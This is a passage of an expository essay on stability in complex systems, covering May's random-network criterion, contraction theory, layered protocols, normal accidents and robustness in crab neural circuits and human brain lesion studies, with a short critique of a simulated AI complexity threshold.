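The advantage does not carry over to large random systems of the kind he analysed. If the 1,000 parts at the limit in the earlier example are sorted into ten separate blocks of 100, every part must affect every other part in its block to keep the same number of links. Each block then has *n* = 100 and *C* = 1, so σ√(*nC*) is still 1. Grouping changes which parts are linked but not how many links each part receives. Blocks of four can do better because the switch from stability to instability is gradual in very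 small systems, and some blocks are stable by luck. A 35% chance that all three blocks are stable means each has about a 70% chance.

All of this assumes that the effects average out to zero. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, studied what happens when they don't. They divided simulated communities of 1,000 species into two groups and moved links so that more fell within the groups, without changing the overall density of links or the distribution of their strengths. They then measured how strongly each species had to regulate itself for the community to be stable, and compared this with an ungrouped community.

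| Average effect of one part on another | Two groups of equal size | Two groups of unequal size |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (a rise in one part tends to lower others) | Moderately more stable | Much smaller benefit, which can turn into harm |
| Close to zero | No difference | Less stable |
| Positive (a rise in one part tends to raise others) | No difference | Less stable |

An example shows how unequal groups reduce stability. Suppose 1,000 parts are split into groups of 750 and 250, with links only within groups and the same density of links in both. To keep the total number of links unchanged, the density must rise to 1.6 times its original value. Each member of the larger group then receives 20% more links than the average part did in the ungrouped system, and the larger group becomes unstable first.

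If the effects are mostly positive, the most dangerous disturbance is all the parts rising together and pushing one another higher. Two equal groups can each do this as well as the whole system could. If the effects are mostly negative, a shared rise dies away quickly, and the remaining danger comes from random variation between links. Dense groups have a little less of that variation because which parts affect each other is less random. A system with links only between the groups is much less stable when effects are negative, because a rise in the first group pushes the second down, which relieves the pressure on the first and lets it rise further.

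Even the moderate benefit almost vanished when Grilli and colleagues simulated something closer to a food web, in which larger species eat smaller ones. They also took three real networks (contacts in a high school, feeding in a lake, and pollination) and gave the links invented strengths. Depending on those strengths, each network could be more or less stable than a version with its links shuffled. So a wiring diagram with clear modules is not, by itself, evidence that the modules keep a system stable. Explaining the stability of a brain or a neural network this way also requires knowing the signs and strengths of the links.

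Modules may still be useful for keeping instability inside one block. May's criterion does not measure this benefit, because it counts the whole system as unstable as soon as one block is, even if the other nine are unaffected. Containment is closer to what the economist Herbert Simon had in mind when he wrote about "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts interact much more within groups than between them.

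### Effects that oppose each other

The kind of link between parts can matter more than the number of links. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, extended May's result to particular kinds of relationship between species and found that predator-prey relationships are stabilising, whereas competition and mutual benefit are destabilising. When prey become more numerous, predators increase and then reduce the prey. The two effects have opposite signs, so the disturbance tends to cancel out.

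If effects still average zero and every link runs both ways, the condition for stability becomes roughly σ√(*nC*)(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the correlation between one part's effect on another and the other's effect on it. It is 0 when the two effects are unrelated and −1 when they are always equal and opposite. With σ and *C* both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 parts at ρ = 0, 4,000 at ρ = −0.5, and about 440 at ρ = +0.5. As ρ approaches −1, the limit grows without bound. This fits the finding that predator-prey networks can remain stable however large and complex they are, provided each predator and its prey are tightly coupled.

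Two of their other results count against equating constraint with weak coupling. Predator-prey networks were less likely to be stable when most interactions were weak, and when they had a realistic food-web structure. The useful constraint in these networks is on how the two directions of a link relate to each other. A rule that only weakened some of the links could disrupt that relation.

### Contraction

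May's rule applies to links drawn at random. Contraction theory, which the engineers Lohmiller and Slotine introduced in 1998, helps a designer who can choose the links. A system is contracting if, whenever two copies of it receive the same inputs, the distance between their states always shrinks at some minimum exponential rate, wherever they started. For example, two identical kitchens might receive the same orders all evening, but one begins with a backlog. If the kitchens are contracting, the difference between them will be too small to notice after a few hours.

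The simplest case has one variable *x*, which changes at the rate −*x* + *u*(*t*), where *u*(*t*) is any input that varies with time. If two copies receive the same *u*, subtracting one from the other cancels it, so their difference *d* changes at the rate −*d*. This difference halves about every 0.7 units of time, even if the input never stops changing. Because the system needs no fixed balance point, the theory is more suitable than May's for anything that has to respond to the world.

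With many variables, the measure of distance may need to weight some directions more than others. A matrix **M** does this by giving a small difference **d** the squared length **d**ᵀ**Md**, which is positive unless **d** is zero. The matrix **J** shows how the rate of change of each variable depends on every variable. The system is contracting when, for some positive β, **Ṁ** + **MJ** + **J**ᵀ**M** < −β**M** in every state and at every time, where **Ṁ** is the rate at which **M** changes. The inequality means that the squared length shrinks in every direction. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021), which applies the theory to recurrent neural networks, gives the condition in this form.

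Some ways of joining contracting systems also preserve contraction. Let *x* change at the rate −*x* + *ay* and *y* at the rate −*y* + *bx*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two links. Each part is contracting on its own.

If *b* is zero, *y* affects *x* but *x* does not affect *y*. The pair is then contracting however large *a* is, because copies of *y* converge first and copies of *x* then receive the same input. If *a* and *b* have opposite signs, such as 2 and −2, each part counteracts the other and the pair is also contracting. If they have the same sign, the pair is contracting only when *ab* is below 1. For example, differences shrink at half the original rate or faster when both are 0.5, but some differences grow when both are 2.

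Tabareau and Slotine's *Notes on Contraction Theory* gives general versions of these conditions on feedback. The first requires the return link to mirror the forward link with its sign reversed, after adjusting for how each part measures distance. The effects of the two links on the total distance then cancel, so the links can be strong. Opposite signs alone are not enough when each part has many variables, and a delay in the links can also break the guarantee. The second condition, "small gain", allows the two parts to reinforce each other but requires the square of the link strength, suitably measured, to be below the product of the two parts' contraction rates.

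Checking one pair at a time would miss longer loops. Suppose three parts stand in a ring, each settles at rate 1 alone, and each affects the next with strength 2. Every link is one-way, so any two parts would be contracting together. But the ring as a whole is unstable, because a disturbance can travel around it and return larger than it started. The ring resembles Loosemore's tiles, which fit their neighbours but still fail over a distance, except that here the designer can calculate the failure in advance.

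Tabareau and Slotine deal with longer loops by sorting the parts into clusters. Two parts belong to the same cluster if each can reach the other by following links. The links between any two clusters therefore all run in one direction, since a route back would have merged the clusters. The whole system is contracting if every cluster is contracting and the links between clusters have bounded strength. A standard algorithm finds the clusters in time proportional to the number of parts plus the number of links. The sorting saves a lot of work in a system organised mostly as a sequence, but none if nearly every part can reach nearly every other, as seems likely in a mind that can apply any piece of knowledge to any problem.

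They also analyse a central part that exchanges signals with many outer parts. For each outer part, they divide the squared strength of its connection to the centre by the outer part's own contraction rate. One of their sufficient conditions is that these numbers add up to less than the centre's contraction rate. If all the rates are 1 and each connection has strength 0.1, each outer part adds 0.01 to the sum, so the condition holds for 99 outer parts but not 100. A designer who adds parts has to weaken the connections, make the parts settle faster or use opposing feedback.

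A system built by joining contracting parts with one-way links is itself contracting, as Wilson's argument needed, and for loops the designer has a condition to check. Constraints on interaction can therefore be sufficient for this kind of stability. These results are also a counterexample to any claim that the behaviour of a large nonlinear system can never be derived from its parts. Loosemore could fairly reply that convergence falls far short of rationality, and that nobody has shown a general intelligence can meet the conditions.

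A guarantee of contraction can also be too loose to be useful. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) derives bounds on the error in a one-way chain under a continuing disturbance. The bound for each part is the sum of its own disturbance and what arrives from the part before it, divided by that part's contraction rate. Suppose all the rates are 1, each link has strength 2, and a steady disturbance produces an error of 0.1 in the first part. The error is 0.2 in the second part and more than 100 in the eleventh. The whole chain is still contracting, and it would recover if the disturbance stopped. With links of strength 0.5, the error would halve at each step. A designer who wants small errors as well as eventual recovery has to limit the strength of even the one-way links.

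### A simulated threshold for AI

Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, applied similar ideas specifically to AI. They proposed that AI systems may become unstable when their complexity passes a critical point, so that further growth makes their performance erratic instead of increasing their ability. They tested this idea in a simulation.

Each simulated AI system consisted of scores on 2, 5, 10 or 20 imaginary benchmarks. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and started at random values up to 0.7. At each step every score changed by a random amount that was positive on average, and the gains became smaller as the score rose. The average score stood for the system's complexity. Once this average passed 0.8, the program applied larger random changes in both directions, with no average gain. As expected, performance rose steadily until the average reached 0.8 and then began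 to fluctuate.

The researchers chose 0.8 by hand and described it as "an arbitrary marker". The program also produces the instability beyond 0.8 by switching to noisier updates at that point. May's threshold, by contrast, follows from assumptions about the links. The simulation shows what performance would look like if a threshold existed, but gives no reason to think one does.

The framework's treatment of complexity is another weak point. An AI system that scores 90% on easy tests counts as more complex than one that scores 50% on hard tests, and changing the benchmark can move the same system across the threshold. The framework includes a general term for the influence of benchmarks on one another, but the update rules given for the experiments omit it, so the scores affect one another only through the average that triggers the switch. This omission is serious because the dispute is about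 interactions. Susnjak and colleagues acknowledge that treating abilities as independent oversimplifies them.

In the simulation, systems with more benchmarks had steadier average scores, as expected with independent noise, which partly cancels in an average. Going from 2 benchmarks to 20 should cut the average's fluctuations by a factor of about three. So if each benchmark represents one part, the simulation makes larger systems look steadier.

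In the second, more useful half of the work, the researchers built a detector for changes in how quickly the spread of scores grows. A detection counted as correct if it came within ten steps after the threshold. On new simulations, the detector succeeded about 63% of the time with 2 benchmarks and 96% with 20. The journal version, Susnjak, Mcintosh and colleagues (2026), compares it with two established methods and finds that the three methods can pick up different signs of instability, from abrupt shifts to gradual increases. Such a detector might be worth running on the scores of real AI systems, where it could reveal a change that nobody had programmed.

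So far the threshold has no support from real systems. The 2024 version used only simulated scores and suggested that the language models of the time would probably stop improving before they became complex enough to cross it. The later version mentions the "jagged capability frontier", meaning that language models do well on some tasks and badly on others. But ordinary gaps in training could produce that unevenness without any critical point, and it is different from scores becoming erratic as a system grows. Better evidence would be a series of increasingly complex models, with complexity measured separately from performance, whose scores began to vary more between versions or training runs above a certain level of complexity.

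### Recovery is not competence

A system can be extremely stable but useless. For example, a program that answers "no" to every question recovers perfectly from any disturbance. Contraction theory guarantees that copies of a system converge on the same behaviour when they get the same inputs, but whether that behaviour is any good depends on how the system was designed or trained.

May's analysis also assumes that a balance point exists. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* calls whether one exists a neglected question in ecology. The equations may balance only if some species has a negative population, which is impossible. Even a workable balance point may disappear when the surroundings change. In *Feasibility and coexistence of large ecological communities*, Grilli, Adorisio and colleagues (2017) distinguish between a community's ability to recover from small disturbances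 and its chance of persisting under new conditions, and note that the second has received much less attention. The second is also closer to what Jen calls robustness.

More stability may even reduce a system's abilities. Susnjak and colleagues review a popular hypothesis that brains and artificial networks work best near the boundary between order and disorder, where they can respond to new information without losing coherence. If the hypothesis is right, increasing the contraction rate past some point would make a system steadier but less capable.

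The conflict is clearest in memory. In a contracting system, the effects of the starting state and past inputs fade over time. That helps when the effect is a backlog or a burst of noise, but a mind also has to remember for years something it heard once. Tabareau and Slotine describe a way to combine contraction with memory. One variable holds a stored value and does not contract, while the rest of the system converges on a state that depends on that value. The variable can store a memory because nothing pulls it back to a fixed value, but this also means that nothing corrects it if noise changes it. The designer still has to decide which disturbances should fade and which should persist.

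## Layered systems in engineering and biology

A proof of contraction describes a system that already exists, but Herbert Simon asked in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) how a complicated system gets built when something keeps disturbing the work. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts and whose customers often phone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora joins ten parts into a small assembly that holds together on its own, then ten small assemblies into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

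Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Tempus needs 1,000 uninterrupted steps in a row. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million, so he needs about 23,000 attempts per watch. The phone rings about once every 100 steps, so an attempt lasts about 100 steps on average, and a watch takes about 2.3 million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten steps each. About nine attempts in ten succeed, so with repeats each assembly takes about 10.6 steps, and the watch takes about 1,170. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. Working without breaks at one step a minute, Hora finishes in less than 20 hours and Tempus in more than four years.

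Completing *n* steps in a row takes an average of [(1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1]/*p* steps, where *p* is the chance of an interruption at each step. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. He compared the work each man loses per interruption, which is 100 steps for Tempus and five for Hora. But most of Hora's attempts succeed, and each successful one takes ten steps, so this comparison overstates Hora's speed by a factor of about two.

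Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call falls to one in a thousand per step, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. If the phone never rings, Tempus is slightly faster, because he needs 1,000 steps, while Hora needs 1,110 to build and join his assemblies.

Simon applied the story to evolution, arguing that complex forms arise much faster when they can be built from stable intermediate forms, and that this is why so many natural systems consist of parts within parts. He warned against taking the numbers seriously, since the assumptions behind them are unrealistic. His argument is also about selection, so it explains why hierarchies are common but doesn't show that they work better once built. Tempus's finished watches may keep time as well as Hora's. The argument also assumes that the small assemblies are stable, which is what the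 strong claim about intelligence has to explain.

### Thick walls and thin partitions

Simon also described how such systems behave when they are nearly decomposable, meaning that their groups of parts interact only weakly with one another. Each group behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long period the groups affect one another only through aggregates, such as their averages.

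His example is a building with perfect insulation from the weather, thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles start at different temperatures. Each room settles to a single temperature after a few hours, and the whole building does after several days. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and each cubicle shares a stretch of wall with one cubicle in the other room. When two neighbouring cubicles differ by one degree, the temperature of each changes at one degree an hour if a partition separates them, but at only a hundredth of a degree an hour if a wall does. Differences within a room then halve about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes about 35 hours to halve. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer in each is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

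This partly answers Loosemore, because weak interactions between groups can let a designer predict the whole from a few averages. The walls make the building easier to describe, and they delay the spread of a disturbance, which gives someone time to notice it. But they do not make the building stable, since the heat would even out sooner without them.

Simon thought that many systems in nature are nearly decomposable, though he conceded that very few imaginable systems are. He also noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances. Physical closeness is therefore a weaker guide to which parts interact strongly in a brain than in a building.

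### Rigid protocols, flexible layers

A protocol restricts the form of what passes between groups but, unlike a wall, may still let a great deal through. *Architecture, constraints, and behavior* (Doyle and Csete, 2011) describes systems made of layers joined by a few shared protocols that rarely change. It calls these protocols "constraints that deconstrain", a phrase borrowed from biology, because a rigid rule at the boundary leaves the parts on either side free to vary.

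Computer hardware and software form a layered system. A program relies on the machine's instructions having their specified effects, whatever circuits carry them out. Engineers can therefore redesign the chip without rewriting the program, and programmers can write new programs for the same chip.

Another such boundary lies inside the hardware. The voltages in a circuit vary continuously and pick up noise. A digital circuit treats every voltage in one range as 0 and every voltage in another as 1, then sends a clean signal to the next circuit. Small errors disappear at each step instead of building up over thousands. This sacrifices some speed and efficiency, but Doyle and Csete point out that digital computers are extremely nonlinear and are still the most repeatable complex systems people build. Nonlinearity was one of Loosemore's four troublesome features, but here it removes the noise.

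In a cell, the shared protocols include the machinery that copies genes from DNA into RNA and then builds proteins from the RNA. This machinery and the genetic code it uses are nearly the same across living things, while genes and proteins vary enormously. A cell can therefore make a protein from a new gene without new machinery, which is how bacteria given the gene for human insulin can produce it.

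The two researchers use clothes to show how much freedom a protocol can leave. A wardrobe with ten kinds of garment and ten garments of each kind allows 10¹⁰ outfits, if an outfit consists of one garment of each kind, worn in its proper place. But the 100 garments can form more than 10³⁰ heaps, so a heap chosen at random has about one chance in 10²⁰ of being an outfit. Working arrangements can therefore be extremely numerous and still be a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements. This means a system can depend on precise organisation and still tolerate many substitutions, as long as they follow the rules.

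Comparing cloth with paper comes close to the test the strong claim needs, which is to remove the constraint while keeping the parts the same. Both are made of fibre, but cloth fibre is spun into yarn and then woven, while paper fibre is stuck together almost at random. Clothes made from paper work in mild conditions but tear easily. Doyle and Csete conclude that the layers between fibre and garment exist for robustness and add little to the basic function. The comparison is only an illustration, since spinning and weaving change the material in several ways at once, but it suggests that a test in easy conditions could miss the benefit of a constraint entirely.

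### Robust yet fragile

Everything on either side of a shared protocol depends on it, so a fault or an attack there can do enormous damage. A virus carries its genes in the standard genetic code, so the cell's machinery reads them and makes more viruses. Bacteria can be made to produce insulin because they use the same code. On the internet, the basic rules for sending data date from a time when the network was small and its users trusted one another. Those rules were very good at keeping the network running when hardware was physically damaged. By 2011, in Doyle and Csete's view, hardware had become more reliable than software, and software more trustworthy than users, so the network was well protected against hardware damage when software and users were the greater threats.

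Tuning a system too closely to expected disturbances can also make it fragile. Carlson and Doyle studied this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a letter from the late 1990s, using a simple model of a forest as a 32 by 32 grid where each site is empty or holds one tree. A spark lands on a site and burns any tree there, along with every tree connected to it through neighbours. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards.

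If trees are placed at random, the yield starts to fall once they fill more than about 59% of the sites, because most of them join into one large patch that a single spark can burn. Carlson and Doyle instead made sparks more likely in one corner and added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. This produced compact patches separated by empty firebreaks, and the patches were smaller where sparks were more common. The yield rose above 90%.

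However, the planned forest is very sensitive to mistakes. One tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, many hit the large patches, and large fires become more common than small ones. A random forest burns more on average, but an extra tree or a change in where sparks land makes little difference to it.

A smaller example with invented numbers shows where the sensitivity comes from. A forester has enough firebreaks to divide a forest into 12 patches and expects 90% of sparks to land in the western half.

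| Patches | Average loss per spark if 90% land in the west | Average loss per spark if they land evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in the west, 3 in the east | 6.7% of the forest | 11.1% |
| 6 in each half | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Both layouts have the same number of patches, so the difference comes from fitting the firebreaks to a forecast. The even layout does slightly worse when the forecast is right and better when it is wrong. Carlson and Doyle say that designers can get this kind of protection by accepting a somewhat lower yield. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002) extends the model to a designer who especially dislikes large losses, and finds that disastrous fires become far less likely. The fragility therefore depends partly on what the designer chooses to optimise.

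Carlson and Doyle stressed that their model does not represent any real system. Nayak, Salim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three mathematical models of how cells grow and divide (*A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, 2008). They report that the fragile mechanisms are targets of drugs in cancer trials. In a more general result, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues found that large networks with linear dynamics can tolerate changes in their weights, or can respond efficiently and carry information over long distances, but cannot be the best at both (*Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, 2020). An intelligence needs some of each, and the result does not rule out a network that is good enough at both. The result is also for linear networks, and brains and artificial neural networks are not linear.

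This makes the strong claim harder to defend. Constraints that evolution or training has fitted to past disturbances may give little protection against new ones, which a *general* intelligence has to handle. A system can also fail in familiar conditions if a critical part is damaged. Some language models, for example, fail badly after losing a few particular weights.

### Strict rules and tight coupling

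The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some industrial systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems combine complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways the operators do not expect, with tight coupling. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US government's health-care research agency, describes coupling as tight when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time, so operators have no chance to stop and think. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an analysis of an aviation case, describes coupling as how easily events in one part affect others, which is closer to its meaning in the kitchen example.

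Perrow's central case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he traced to four separate failures. The operators did not realise a relief valve had stuck open, because a light in the control room suggested it had closed. Lake Peigneur in Louisiana is a simpler case. An oil rig drilled through the bed of the lake into a salt mine, and the lake drained into the mine within seven hours, though nobody died. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents*, the people running each operation did not understand how the two were related. Nobody had planned a connection between the rig and the mine, so no rule limited what could pass through it.

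"Tight" constraint is easy to confuse with tight coupling, but a strict rule can go with either kind of coupling.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | All the plates for a table must leave the kitchen together | Orders arrive as written tickets, which wait on a rail |
| Few rules | A packed crowd, where every push moves the next person | People browsing in a large bookshop |

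The ticket rail loosens coupling because the rule is strict. If the grill falls behind, tickets pile up, but the waiters can go on taking orders. An operating system similarly gives each program its own set of addresses and controls which physical memory they refer to, so one program's failure need not damage the memory another is using. The rule about plates, however, tightens coupling, so counting rules is a poor way to predict stability. A rule that changes neither the number nor the strength of the links would not move May's threshold for random systems.

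Perrow recommended making dangerous systems simpler in their interactions and looser in their coupling, or abandoning them if that was impossible. He distrusted extra safeguards because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. His publisher's example is Chernobyl, where Perrow notes that tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. *Degeneracy*, a 2010 paper on biological systems, makes a similar point about parts that evolution adds for robustness, which can bring new weaknesses. How a designer imposes a constraint therefore matters, because removing a link simplifies a system while adding a monitor for that link complicates it.

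A *Book Review* of Perrow's work describes a further dilemma. Systems with unpredictable interactions need operators who can act quickly on their own, but tightly coupled systems need central control, because each operator's actions affect everyone else. In some cases, a strict interface may resolve this by loosening the coupling enough that people on one side can improvise without endangering the other.

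Perrow's evidence comes mostly from accidents. It shows convincingly how complex, tightly coupled systems fail, but it cannot show how often, because that would require counting similar systems that ran for decades without trouble.

### What constraint costs in adaptability

If parts cannot disturb one another, they may also be unable to help one another when something new happens. The economist Robin Hanson describes a biological version of this problem on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Skeletons evolved a particular design with no spare bones to take on new roles, so they adapt slowly. A single-celled organism makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment and can combine them in different ways. This takes more resources but lets the organism live in more places. Hanson suspects that human intelligence is general because the brain similarly has a large stock of tools that it can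 connect in many ways, though he does not test the idea.

Bennett formalises the objection. He treats a policy as a constraint on behaviour and calls it weaker the more behaviours it permits. His "Law of the Stack" concerns a system in which each layer is built from the behaviour of the layer below. If the policy at one layer permits *n* behaviours, each can supply at most one building block for the next layer up, and *n* blocks can form at most 2ⁿ combinations. The number of correct outputs at the higher layer, plus the number of spare options its best policy leaves open, therefore cannot exceed 2ⁿ, which is eight when the lower layer permits three behaviours.

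The theorem sets an upper limit on adaptability, so freedom in the lower layer makes adaptability above it possible but does not produce it. The limit also rises very fast with the number of permitted behaviours. With 100 behaviours it is above 10³⁰, so a fairly strict lower layer may still leave the layer above many options, as a fixed set of machine instructions does for software. Bennett could reply that he measures intelligence by how little data and energy a system needs to adapt, and that a fixed layer can be wasteful even if it can run anything. That is plausible, but his theorem counts options and does not measure energy.

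His argument about cancer begins with systems he calls over-constrained, in which some layer has no correct policy left. Suppose one cell can survive with behaviour 1, 2 or 3, and another with 3, 4 or 5. The only policy they can share is behaviour 3. If a command from a higher layer forbids it, or a harsher environment makes it fatal, no shared policy remains, and the group can continue only by losing a member. The cell that leaves is free to adopt behaviour 4 or 5, regardless of the effect on the others.

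Within Bennett's definitions, this shows that tighter control can destroy cooperation, but it assumes that the parts can act independently and have their own goals. He notes that a graphics processor taken out of a computer does nothing. The warning therefore applies much better to companies, armies and groups of AI agents than to the layers of a single neural network.

The comparison with cancer also supports Bennett's argument less than it seems to. He relies on a theory that cancer starts when cells lose contact with the signals that make them part of a body, so even on his account the problem begins with a loss of communication. Biologists more often describe cancer as a failure of the controls on cell growth, which would mean the cells have too little constraint. Bennett accepts that constraints can be too loose to hold a collective together, and he leaves the experiments to future work.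 He suggests, for example, simulating groups with different amounts of delegated control and then changing their surroundings abruptly.

In *Intelligence as Computation* (2024), the roboticist Oliver Brock objects to strict interfaces more directly. Software engineers usually decide in advance what information two components will exchange, and keep it as simple as possible. Brock agrees that this confines errors to the component where they occur. But designers cannot foresee every situation, and in an unfamiliar one, a component may need information that no other component was designed to send. He proposes "diverse, active component interaction", in which components can exchange many kinds of information and change their behaviour in response.

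Brock's most striking evidence is an experiment in which researchers grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail. The tissue grew a connection from the eye to the nervous system, and the tadpole began to respond to light falling on it. Brock also mentions that cells reuse pieces of genetic information in different combinations to make different proteins, that neighbouring cells exchange signals through channels between them, and that patients seem less likely to reject transplanted intestines if they also receive a liver.

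These examples show that living parts can cooperate in ways nobody planned. They do not show that free interaction causes robustness, because none compares similar organisms that differ in how freely their parts interact. Several also fit Doyle and Csete's account quite well. In two of them, the parts interact in a fixed way that can serve different uses: the grafted eye may be useful because its nerve cells signal in much the same way as the tadpole's own, and the cell reads recombined genetic pieces with its standard machinery.

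Brock describes his principle as speculative and far from a concrete recipe. He says that even a vague understanding of it has helped his group build robust, award-winning robots, but these were not a controlled comparison either. He also thinks that such components have to be developed together, which would make it much harder to replace one part without changing the others. A fair test would use two robots with the same components and training. The first robot's components could exchange only fixed messages, while the second's could request anything from one another. If Brock is right, the second robot should cope better with unfamiliar surroundings, but it might do worse when one component sends nonsense.

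## Brains: variation, damage and genetic disruption

Crabs and lobsters show almost the reverse of that comparison between robots. The parts of one small circuit differ a great deal from animal to animal, but its behaviour stays much the same. This circuit is in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire one after another in a cycle of about a second and a half. The first group sets the pace and repeatedly silences the other two, which fire as they recover, one sooner than the other.

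Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of this circuit, simplified to three neurons and seven connections. Each neuron came in five or six versions. Each connection had one of five or six strengths, from zero to a level that almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. The researchers compared the output with recordings from 99 lobsters. About 20% of the simulated circuits fired in the right order, and 452,516 of those (2.2% of the total) also fell within the normal lobster range on all 15 measures of timing.

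The successful circuits were very different from one another. They included every possible combination of the model neurons, and six of the seven connections could have any strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from the earlier follower to the later one, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. It exceeded 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the simulations went up to 100. Even among circuits whose timing matched a chosen example to within 10% on every measure, most connections varied over the full range.

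### Loose one at a time, tight together

Each part can vary widely even when few combinations work, as in a salad dressing. Suppose a dressing tastes right only if it contains equal amounts of honey and vinegar, and a cook can use from one to ten whole spoonfuls of each. Either ingredient can vary tenfold, yet only 10 of the 100 possible pairs are balanced. Doubling the honey without changing the vinegar would spoil a good dressing, but someone who measured only the honey in many good dressings would conclude that the amount hardly matters.

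In the simulated circuit, the pacemaker affects each follower through a fast connection and a slow one. In the successful circuits, the follower that fires first tended to receive a strong fast connection and a weak slow one, while the follower that fires second tended to receive a strong slow connection. This lets the first follower recover sooner. In two of the failed circuits, the pattern was roughly reversed, and so was the firing order. The circuit therefore depends on a constraint, but the constraint is mostly on how connections combine, so checking the strength of each connection separately would miss it.

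This is degeneracy, since different settings produce the same function. But a population can contain many balanced circuits even if each would fail after a sudden change to a single connection. Prinz and colleagues suggest that an animal compensates for such a change by adjusting other properties, partly in response to its own neural activity. If so, feedback may keep the circuit within its constraint.

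The figure of 2.2% depends on the values the researchers chose to test, and they used only model neurons that already behaved like real ones. All 20 million circuits had the same wiring diagram, with only inhibitory connections. The simulations therefore show that connection strengths can vary widely within a fixed diagram, but they did not test new connections or excitatory ones. However, the variation does not seem limited to this model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of circuits with closely matched rhythms, in which seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of their permitted range.

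Interactions can also steady parts that would be erratic alone. Prinz and colleagues cite work on versions of this circuit whose neurons behave chaotically in isolation. These versions can produce a regular rhythm only if every neuron receives input from at least one other, so removing a connection that looks unnecessary could destroy the rhythm. Coupling supplies the stability here, whereas in May's model it threatens parts that are already stable.

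### Heat and acid

Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many important parameters measured in real ganglia vary two- to sixfold between animals. Marder suggests that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution. The animals all cope well with large changes in their surroundings, but extreme changes make some circuits "crash" and reveal differences hidden under ordinary conditions.

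Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, tested circuits from 15 crabs in increasingly acidic or alkaline saline. The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, about a 500-fold change in hydrogen ion concentration. At the extremes, pH 5.5 and 10.4, some circuits kept going while others weakened or fell silent. They usually failed in stages and recovered through the same stages in reverse order once normal saline was restored.

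This tolerance surprised the researchers because moderate acid can reduce the currents through a neuron's ion channels by up to 60% in other animals. One possible explanation is that acid affects many parts at once and leaves the balance between them roughly intact. When the researchers used a drug to block most of the connections between neurons, a pacemaker neuron in one preparation lost most of its slow rhythm at pH 6.7, which intact circuits generally tolerated. The connections may have been protecting the rhythm, but across all the preparations the neuron's bursting slowed significantly only at pH 5.5.

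Tolerance also differs between circuits in the same animal. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* reports that, in living crabs, the heart rhythm withstood high temperatures better than the pyloric rhythm. The pyloric circuit also depends partly on outside signals. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) analysed recordings from 426 crabs and noted that the rhythm can become irregular when experimenters cut the nerve that brings in signals from other ganglia. They classed 57% of their 20-second samples as regular, but the samples mix normal conditions with many kinds of disturbance, so this figure does not measure how often the rhythm survives disturbance.

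*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models with different parameters but similar output. The rhythm tolerated changes in the connections between neurons better than changes in the ion channels within them. In these models, at least, the properties of the components need tighter control than the strengths of their interactions, which counts against the view that constraints on interaction matter most.

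### Which injuries lower test scores

Researchers cannot adjust the connections in a person's brain one at a time, so they study people who have had strokes, tumours or surgery. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared part of their performance general intelligence, or *g*. Fluid intelligence, which is closely related, is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge.

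Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, derived a measure of *g* from several cognitive tests taken by 241 patients with damage to limited areas of the brain. Low scores were associated with damage to a fairly small network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including the white matter that carries signals between regions. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, told Caltech they had found that intelligence depends on particular areas rather than on how the whole brain functions.

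In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) reached a similar conclusion from 80 patients. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues later used the same patients for a more precise test. The multiple-demand system is a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Language regions lie beside it, so a frontal lesion can damage either or both. The researchers mapped the two systems in healthy people and estimated how much of each one every patient had lost. They used age and a reading test to estimate each patient's fluid intelligence before the injury, then compared that estimate with the patient's scores on two sets of puzzles.

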